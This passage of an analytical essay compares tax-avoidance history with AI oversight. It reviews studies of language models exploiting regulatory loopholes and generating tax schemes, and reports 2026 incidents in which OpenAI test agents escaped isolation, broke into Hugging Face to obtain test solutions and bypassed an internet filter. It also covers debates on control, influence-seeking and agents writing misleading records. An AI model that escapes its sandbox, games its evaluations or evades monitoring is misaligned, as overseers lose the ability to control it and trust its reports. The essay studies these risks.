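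The safeguards mostly failed. Models often refused when the researchers told them to hack a system but almost never when the task was to score well, even though the plans exploited loopholes either way. When the researchers asked the main model whether its own plans were exploitative, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the share of fixes that the model rediscovered. One likely reason is that larger penalties don't affect plans that never trigger them.

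### A hundred rounds of patching

Liu and colleagues continued the training for 100 rounds in five of the real rule systems.

| Rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (counting from 0) | Historical fixes rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
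| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

People who think gaming stays limited can point to the scores, which measure what the gamer gains. No rule system produced a new best score after round 50. The model generally found the most profitable loopholes early, and less profitable ones after patches closed those. In the last round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five systems, although six plans a round is a small sample.

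People who think gaming is only delayed can point to the number of loopholes, which kept growing through all 100 rounds. Many patches blocked the wording of a plan but left its mechanism usable. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans followed the language of the patches more closely while exploiting much the same weakness. These later plans scored lower, but a real regulator would probably find them harder to detect.

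The experiment can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't measure total losses. Each score measures the gain from using a plan once, whereas a promoter can sell the same scheme to a thousand people. The simulated regulator also patched each loophole after a single round, while real authorities often took years. The gaming therefore continued even when the overseers responded about as fast as possible. The researchers also did not measure what 58 patches would cost a drug company that was not gaming the rules.

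The officials in these simulations were also language models. Google's Gemini-3-flash scored the plans, wrote the patches and judged whether a plan matched a historical fix. Human annotators checked a sample of 100 of these matches and agreed with the model on 93, but the two annotators agreed with each other on only 83, so the right answer was not always clear. Annotators also accepted about 90 per cent of the simulator's interpretations of what a plan involved.

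The model might also have learned to game the simulator instead of the rules. To test this, the researchers showed it 441 pairs of plans and asked which plan the simulator would score higher. It was right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. This is only partly reassuring, because training can push a model towards a simulator's quirks even if the model can't identify them when asked. None of the checks shows that a plan would work against a real airline or court. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of damage.

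### Models and real tax law

Human experts had a larger part in an earlier study, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). The researchers wrote out 36 known American tax schemes step by step, which took at least nine hours of expert time per scheme. Of these, 29 came from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. The researchers left out schemes that depend on disputed valuations, as the conservation easements did.

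For each scheme, the researchers gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert graded the 72 answers from 0 to 3, and an answer could earn full marks without matching the known scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview earned full marks on 11 of its 36 answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7 of its 36. Both models date from 2024, and the companies have since released much stronger ones, so these scores are probably a poor guide to what AI systems can do now.

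One of the 11 strategies from o1-preview appears to be new. It gives a taxpayer most of the loss on a pair of offsetting investments and little of the matching gain. The expert graded it as workable, and the research team then searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources and found no earlier version. The paper reports no independent check. Advisers keep their schemes secret, so one could have thought of it before without any public record.

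The team doubts that the strategy would succeed. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* quotes their later Tax Notes article, which calls it "probably a loser in court" and says that taxpayers would probably have to report it to the IRS. These doubts can be consistent with the strategy's full marks, because the expert graded it against the laws in the prompt, while a judge could also reject it for having no business purpose, as in Evelyn Gregory's case. The team still called the strategy a wake-up call about the risk to tax revenue.

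Models were also poor at rejecting schemes that don't work. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that it would certainly fail, then asked four models whether the scheme was still viable, meaning that a taxpayer could at least make a reasonable case for it. OpenAI's o3 called 12 of the broken schemes viable, Gemini 2.5 called 14, Claude 4 called 20 and Llama 3.3 called 31. Asked instead whether the schemes were legally correct, the first three models rejected all 36, but only because the team had reworded the broken steps until they did. A tax authority using such a model to search for loopholes would have to check many false alarms, and a careless promoter using one might sell schemes that fail.

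Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, translated a small set of tax laws into code and had a program search for profitable ways to set up a multinational company. The most profitable arrangements relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law that are part of a well-known extension of the Double Irish. The researchers had chosen the laws with that scheme in mind, so they were testing whether the method works rather than looking for new schemes.

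The research can help tax authorities or tax avoiders. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to IRS researchers but published only five, partly to keep the rest from tax avoiders.

### A planner against an auditor

The other studies of tax law did not include a tax authority. *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya, 2025), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set two language models against each other. A planner proposed transactions that would reduce tax without looking suspicious, an auditor wrote patterns for spotting them, and each adapted to the other. Both worked on a single known scheme, iBOB, which inflates basis, as Son of BOSS did.

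The planner kept finding the scheme, along with versions that worked better than the known ones. The auditor's patterns became more precise in response. Neither side won for good, and the simulation swung between avoidance and enforcement.

Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, saw the same swings with the same scheme years before language models could play either part. They described the swings as expected when two sides evolve against each other, so the pattern probably owes more to that design than to anything special about AI. Like the cat-and-mouse game over British schemes, the swings fit both the view that gaming is limited and the view that it is only delayed. They would favour the first view only if they stayed the same size when the planner improved faster than the auditor.

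### AI at the tax authority

Real tax authorities use AI as well. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Part of the increase came from the IRS being slow to list many of its older projects. Of the uses counted in 2025, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation.

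These tools typically search large numbers of tax returns and give each a risk score, and an official then decides whether to audit. They can help the IRS notice schemes sooner, though noticing them was seldom the slowest step. One official told GAO that the IRS might not use a model built to choose returns for audit, because it might lack the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits would also leave the IRS with less data for training its next models.

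The IRS lost much of its AI expertise in the staff cuts of 2025. Its research unit lost 63 people who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of the unit. The team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Another team, which developed AI tools for the technology chief, halved in size and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. A hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing them, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the IRS had not identified the AI skills it needed or made a plan to fill the gaps. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

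In 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $79.4 billion to spend through 2031, but later laws cut this to about $25.9 billion. Little of the money goes to AI. The agency's research unit expected to spend about $32 million on it in the 2026 fiscal year.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

The clearest case of AI systems gaming a measure outside a simulation began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and had tried to isolate them from the internet.

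The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal system that stores software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached the solutions to the test. OpenAI first explained this as an attempt to get those answers. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be working out how the test was scored. METR counted about 1,200 agents using an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

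The known damage was small compared with what the agents could reach. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* (Shivam) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was the test solutions in five datasets. The agents had also used another company's customer environment as a base.

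OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the attack began, and told the public on 21 July.

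The lag is much longer if measured from the earliest sign. OpenAI reported that its agents used the package system to message one another in May and caused an outage in it in early July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors made a similar mistake.

OpenAI promised tighter network restrictions, more isolated test environments, stronger access controls and better monitoring. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one type of training for its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

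In the next escape, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. But the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer when agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

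On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

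## Does the record justify optimism about overseeing stronger AI systems?

OpenAI was able to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests had exposed the problem before release. People disagree about whether overseers will keep catching such problems once AI systems are more capable than they are. Both optimists and pessimists compare AI systems to clever employees, advisers or taxpayers, but few have argued from tax history. Those who mention tax avoidance mostly use it as an illustration, without asking how much it cost or how long schemes lasted.

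### Do cleverer agents cost more?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a well-known case for optimism in his 2019 blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists call someone who is paid to act for another person an agent, and the person who pays a principal. Agents usually know things that their principals don't, so they can often earn more than it would otherwise take to hire them. Economists call the extra an agency rent. Hanson's argument goes roughly as follows:

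1. People who delegate work to an AI system are principals, and the system is their agent.
2. Economic models of delegation usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, so the models already cover agents of unlimited intelligence.
3. These models typically find modest rents and modest losses.
4. Nobody has shown that AI systems differ radically from the agents in the models.
5. So more capable AI systems should not leave people much worse off.

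Hanson also thinks that people who delegate twice as much get about twice the benefit and lose about twice as much to their agents. In his example, a twelve-year-old king or queen needs help running a kingdom, and he suspects the child would be better off with cleverer helpers.

A perfectly rational agent can cost little. Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project worth $1 million if it succeeds. The project has a 90 per cent chance of success if the manager works hard, which costs him $40,000 in effort, and a 50 per cent chance if he coasts. The owner sees only the result, so she offers a bonus of slightly more than $100,000 for success. Hard work then earns the manager about $90,000 on average, or $50,000 after subtracting his effort. Coasting earns him slightly less, so he works hard. The $50,000 is his rent, the amount he earns beyond the cost of his effort, and it is about 6 per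 cent of the $900,000 the project is worth on average. A more intelligent manager would cost no more.

But the manager in this example has only two options, and the owner knows both. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made this point in reply to Hanson. A perfectly rational agent chooses the best action from a list the economist wrote, and the principal nearly always knows the whole list. A more intelligent agent may also think of actions that aren't on the list. Suppose the manager finds a way to fake success for $10,000 that leaves the owner with a $5 million loss. He now gains about $90,000 by faking and $50,000 by working. A larger bonus doesn't help, because faking always earns the bonus and costs him less than working. An owner who knew about the fake could hire an inspector or cancel the project, but one who didn't would pay the bonus and discover the loss later.

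Carlier and Davidson also asked contract theorists for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found only two papers. They add that small changes in the assumptions greatly change the results of such models. Hanson replies that one can dismiss any theory this way, because no theory covers every combination of assumptions, and that people who think AI is different should build the missing models. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such models would settle much. The $5 million loss in the example follows from the assumption that the manager can fake success and the owner doesn't know it.

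The tax record gives Hanson some support that does not depend on a model. Large British companies can afford the best advisers, yet they leave a much smaller share of their corporation tax unpaid than small companies do. This suggests that skill at gaming is not what mainly determines how much tax goes unpaid. But HMRC watches large companies far more closely than small ones, and its figures leave out profits that companies move abroad lawfully.

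The banking record gives much less reason for optimism, because it shows that agents can gain little while their principals lose a great deal. If gaming caused even 1 per cent of the output loss in the United States during the crisis, it cost at least $60 billion, or about twelve years of what banks saved by using conduits. American regulators knew that conduits existed but misjudged their consequences, which did as much harm as not knowing about them would have.

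Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who writes about AI risk, responded to Hanson's example of a young monarch with historical cases. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector took the throne as Richard III, and Edward was probably murdered. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief minister deposed him. Advisers and generals have also overthrown many adult rulers, so these cases alone don't show that a gap in ability is dangerous. That would require evidence that children lost their thrones more often than adults, and nobody in this exchange compared the rates.

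Armstrong's more general point is stronger. Economists mostly study agents whom courts will punish for going too far, and most models assume that a court will enforce any contract. Monarchs often had no such court. Nearly all the evidence on tax and banking also comes from strong states. The tax system broke down in classical Japan, where the provincial governors who collected tax often owed their careers to the families they were supposed to tax.

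One argument for optimism is that people will stop using AI systems if they can't enforce their terms on them. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit this prediction. But bankers in 2007 kept lending because each feared losing business to the others. And an owner who doesn't know that an AI system is faking compliance has no reason to stop using it.

### Will AI help the overseers enough?

A different argument for optimism is that overseers will have AI too. This would keep gaming limited only if overseers get AI roughly as good as the gamers have, if it helps them close loopholes about as much as it helps gamers find them, and if they act on its findings.

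Government access to strong AI models is mostly a political choice. A rich government can outspend almost any private adviser, and could reserve the strongest models for its own use for a few months. But the IRS lost much of its AI staff in 2025, and public agencies usually adopt new technology more slowly and cautiously than private firms.

The technology does look useful for writing laws. Fratrič and colleagues suggest that governments or independent groups could run every new law through a program that searches for loopholes and publish the results. The main obstacle they found was translating legal rules into code, which even the larger language models of early 2025 did not do well enough. Later models may do it well enough, but a search before a law passes can still cover only the arrangements and interpretations of the law that the program represents.

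The assumption that overseers will act has the least historical support. Officials knew about most of the large tax schemes for years before anyone closed them. The American easement industry lobbied against a limit on deductions for five years, and AI would not have shortened that period.

The capacity to check AI work may also become scarce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of AI work will keep falling, while the cost of verifying it will not, because verification depends on human time and experience. Companies will then profit from using systems that nobody has properly checked, since they keep the gains and share the risks with everyone else. The number of competent checkers could even shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over. These predictions come from a theoretical model, not from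 measurements.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence if the systems have the same blind spots. Suppose four checks each miss 10 per cent of bad cases. If their mistakes are independent, one bad case in 10,000 gets past all four. If half of each check's mistakes are on cases that all four miss, about one in 20 gets through, which is 500 times as many. Ratings, bank models, auditors and supervisors failed together in this way in 2008. AI checkers built by different companies from different data would share fewer blind spots, but many companies train on much the same text.

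### The contest of speed

Legislators can try to anticipate loopholes when they draft a rule, or let judges apply a broad standard afterwards. Both methods are slow. A bill that officials draft with the best AI model of 2027 may take effect after advisers have a better one. Regulators also have to publish their rules, while the people looking for loopholes can work in private.

Weisbach's argument for broad standards assumed that they would remove most of the reward for finding mistakes. If AI makes searching take almost no effort, even a small reward may be worth pursuing, and courts could face far more cases than they can hear. If the authorities can close 20 schemes a year and promoters launch ten, there is no backlog. If promoters launch 100, the number of open schemes keeps growing by 80 a year and reaches 400 after five years. This estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because a single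 ruling can defeat many similar schemes, as with the 82 variants of the British partnership scheme.

Cheap legal advice also exposes laws that nobody has yet bothered to attack. A rule about small grants or parking permits may have many loopholes and still work, because hiring a lawyer would cost more than the grant or permit is worth.

But rule-makers have advantages too. They decide what counts as success, since they can choose which court hears a dispute, who has to prove what and how long a case may last. They can take six months to test a draft rule privately with a strong model. They can also require a licence for an activity instead of listing what is prohibited, which leaves much less room for clever readings. AI might make standards more predictable if companies could use a model trained on past judgments to estimate how a court would rule on a deal. Most of these measures sacrifice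 some liberty or fairness, so governments could defend them for a few dangerous activities but hardly for the whole legal system.

Laws about AI are as open to gaming as tax law. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400. The government closed this loophole a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, and in April 2025 the government began requiring licences for that too. Gaming weakened the rules, but they still denied Chinese buyers Nvidia's best chips.

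In the short story *April 15, 2040*, a tax authority fails to stop cheating even with AI auditors, so it offers a truce. Taxpayers would promise to stop cheating, the authority would forgive past fraud, and Congress would keep taxes reasonable. The deal takes effect if 90 per cent of the taxpayers in each bracket sign, and AI assistants advise their owners on the decision. Real tax authorities have made similar offers. Most known investors in the Son of BOSS tax shelter accepted one, but they did so because the IRS could credibly threaten them with something worse.

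### Russell's comparison with tax law

In *Human Compatible* (2019), UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell expects attempts to control AI systems with rules to fail. He imagines a household robot, Robbie, who serves his owner, Harriet, and cares about nobody else. If the law makes Harriet pay for any harm Robbie does, Robbie has a reason to do harm that nobody can trace. Robbie will also find countless ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense without breaking any law. Societies would end up passing "hundreds of new laws every day" to keep up.

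In an interview quoted by Make Tech Easier, Russell compared listing everything a machine must not do to writing tax law, which people always find ways around. However many rules surround a more intelligent system, he said, "it finds a way to do what it wants". He argues that rules cannot control a system that pursues a fixed goal and is more intelligent than the people who wrote them, because every set of rules has gaps and the system will find those gaps.

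People have always found ways around tax law, which strongly supports the claim that every set of rules has gaps. Yet Britain still collects about 94 per cent of the tax due, so rules with gaps can work well enough if something else stops most people from exploiting them. According to Russell, people often leave loopholes alone because they understand the moral principles behind the law, or because they aren't ingenious enough to find them. An AI system might lack both restraints, so the success of tax law among humans is limited evidence that similar rules would restrain a machine.

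Russell's solution is to stop giving machines fixed goals. A machine should instead try to satisfy human preferences, know that it is uncertain what they are, and ask before doing anything drastic. Such a machine would have no reason to look for gaps in its instructions. No tax system has ever been able to rely on taxpayers to ask what lawmakers meant instead of looking for gaps.

Several other writers use the same comparison. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a company whose lawyers avoid tax legally as a human example of reward hacking, and compares companies that influence the legal process with AI systems that interfere with the source of their own rewards. Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* gives examples of companies influencing the legal process, including a tax break that lobbyists obtained for oil and gas partnerships in 2017. The comparison helps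 explain how gaming works, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* goes on to describe an AI that eliminates disease by eliminating all life. Nothing in the history of tax avoidance resembles this, partly because tax avoiders want to live in the society whose taxes they avoid.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not dispute that people normally learn from mistakes. His argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is that this method stops working at a certain point:

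1. Engineers usually make a technology safe by trying it, watching it fail and fixing it.
2. An AI system that is powerful enough could kill everyone if its makers failed to control it.
3. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on a much stronger one.
4. So the makers must succeed on the first attempt that really matters, without having practised under the same conditions.

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, makes a narrower claim in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argues that if people can find and fix problems by trial and error, they will probably do so anyway. Researchers who want to reduce the risk should therefore prepare for cases where trial and error fails, for example because a system hides its faults or gains power too quickly. His argument does not establish how likely those cases are.

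The record strongly supports the premise that people rely on trial and error. Congress ended the mass market in tax shelters after two decades of losses, and regulators closed the conduit loophole after the conduits had failed. The record can't show whether an AI failure would be irreversible, because every state in the modern record survived its losses. But the 73 years without a general American banking panic show that a long run of tolerable losses is poor evidence against a much larger loss to come.

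The main uncertainty is whether people will learn what they need to know from the failures of weaker systems before stronger ones fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped and caused limited damage, and the company tightened its controls afterwards. OpenAI seems to have caught the September escape sooner, which may be a sign that trial and error is working. But the agents got out by a different route that time, much as promoters found new reliefs after Parliament closed the old ones. Yudkowsky's concern is about systems that can do much more than these agents could, so a good record with small escapes would be only modestly reassuring.

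### Losing control by degrees

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described a slower danger in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), to which Hanson was replying. His argument is the closest of these to the view that gaming is only delayed. Christiano observes that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would be good for Bob. As AI takes over more work, society gets better at raising its measures, but the measures drift away from what people wanted. Companies report profits that come from manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints without reducing crime. People may never agree on a moment when things went wrong.

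Some systems may also learn to seek influence, because influence helps them score well on almost any measure. These systems would behave well while overseers could still correct them. In the second part of the scenario, a shock causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people can't recover control.

Both the gradual failure and the sudden one have partial precedents. Japan's imperial court lost its tax base so gradually that no single year marks the collapse. The tax gap can also fall while lawful profit shifting grows, so a measure can improve as the thing people care about gets worse. The sudden failure resembles August 2007, when lenders everywhere stopped lending to conduits within days.

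One reason for optimism is that life has generally improved since the industrial revolution, even as people have relied more and more on imperfect measures. Britain's measured tax gap has also stayed within a narrow range for twenty years. Christiano could accept both facts, because in his scenario people may keep getting richer for a while.

Hanson took Christiano to be predicting enormous agency rents. Christiano later told Carlier and Davidson that he expects ordinary rents, and that the danger lies in what AI systems eventually do with them. Suppose AI systems keep 1 per cent of a country's output every year and invest it at 8 per cent, while the economy grows at 3 per cent. After 30 years they own assets worth about two-thirds of a year's output, and after 60 years more than three years' worth, which is over half of private wealth in a typical rich country. The example assumes that the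 systems can own property, spend nothing and keep earning the same return, all of which are doubtful. Human gamers rarely accumulate influence this way, because they retire, die and spend their gains.

### How far the record reaches

Tax history offers little evidence about overseeing AI systems far more capable than people, because it covers humans overseeing humans. Promoters were often better paid and better informed than tax officials, but officials could usually understand a scheme once they saw it. The IRS explained Son of BOSS to the public with one round-number example. Schneier fears that an AI told to maximise profit legally would find tricks that nobody could understand even when examining them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes this warning and concludes that penalties alone would fail against such a system, since nobody can punish a trick they never notice. In the 80,000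 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell said he knew of no example in nature or human society of the relationship people would have with far more capable machines that still serve them. If he is right, tax history gives little support to his pessimism or to anyone's optimism. The record is a better guide to AI systems that are roughly as capable as a good tax lawyer, only faster and cheaper.

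### Would the six limits hold for AI systems?

Bankers who game the rules still need their country to function, because their savings and children are there. AI systems need electricity, chips and maintenance, all of which people control for now, but a system that pursues a single task may lose nothing if it damages a company or a country. Russell argues that almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, so needing electricity could even make a system more dangerous.

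A commentary published by LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, proposes deliberately giving highly capable AI systems a stake in cooperation. They would have basic legal rights, especially the right to make contracts, so that they gain more from trade than from conflict. Companies and countries with opposing aims already coexist on such terms. But trade is attractive only to a system that can't easily take what it wants. A system that could copy itself beyond its owners' reach, as Kazaa's founders moved their company beyond the reach of Dutch courts, would have less reason to keep its bargains.

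Of the six limits, cost weakens soonest. Fees of $5,000 kept Fleischer's small foreign shareholder from avoiding $3,000 of tax. If an AI system does the work for $500, he gains $2,500, and so do thousands of small investors like him. Some obstacles remain, because the bank may still fail and regulators can require a licence or a human signature. When an AI system games its own training measure, doing so takes almost no extra work, because it learns by trying different strategies.

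Judges can cancel a tax advantage that lawmakers did not intend, and overseers can reject an AI system's work if it defeats the purpose of the task. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) proposes core laws that state the spirit of whole fields, such as what taxes are for and why it matters that people pay their fair share. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier argues that ambiguity protects most human systems from AI hacking for now, but that the tax code and financial rules are more exposed because they are precise and almost entirely digital.

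Overseers of AI have one advantage over judges. Broad standards can be unfair to honest taxpayers, but a company can retrain or delete its own software without worrying about being unfair to it. But the higher British tax courts decide only about ten avoidance cases a year, so advisers have few chances to study the judges' mistakes, while a model in training may receive millions of judgments from the same human or automated judge and can learn exactly where that judge goes wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* raises the further difficulty that AI systems may come to write legal doctrine as well as follow it. The paper leaves open whether they could learn to treat the law as binding, and predicts that they would game any test of whether they had.

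An AI system has no money to repay, so courts can collect only from its owner. This gives owners a reason to be careful, though Russell's robot shows how it can also reward concealment. Overseers can sometimes undo harm more completely than a tax authority can, for example by restoring a database from a backup. They can also rerun the same model in the same situation a thousand times to learn what it does, which nobody can do with a tax shelter promoter. But they can't retrieve private code that someone has already copied or take back a model whose full files are public. The threat of punishment also affects only a system that takes later consequences into account, and a system trained to score well on one short task may not.

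If 300 people share a secret and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, somebody will probably talk. But 300 copies of one AI model may all make the same choice, because they share the same training. If they always act alike, and the chance of talking is still 1 per cent, the secret has a 99 per cent chance of lasting the year.

Companies can compensate by recording everything their systems do, which they could never do with bankers, and having a different model read the records. But records help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI missed some of the warning signs before its agents broke out. A system may also learn to write misleading records if it can detect that they are being read.

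Governments were able to rescue banks in 2008 and 2023 because they could create or borrow more money than the banks had lost. The equivalent for AI is the power to switch a system off and carry on without it, since money won't stop a system that is still causing damage. In 2026 OpenAI could say it would pause most tool-based work by its most capable models because OpenAI itself would bear most of the losses. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on the same models, switching them off could do more damage than many of the failures it was meant to stop. Operators might then leave a misbehaving system running, as supervisors left insolvent American banks open in the 1980s. Keeping the ability to do without the models would mean paying for staff and older systems that seem unnecessary in ordinary years, and competition would push companies to cut them.
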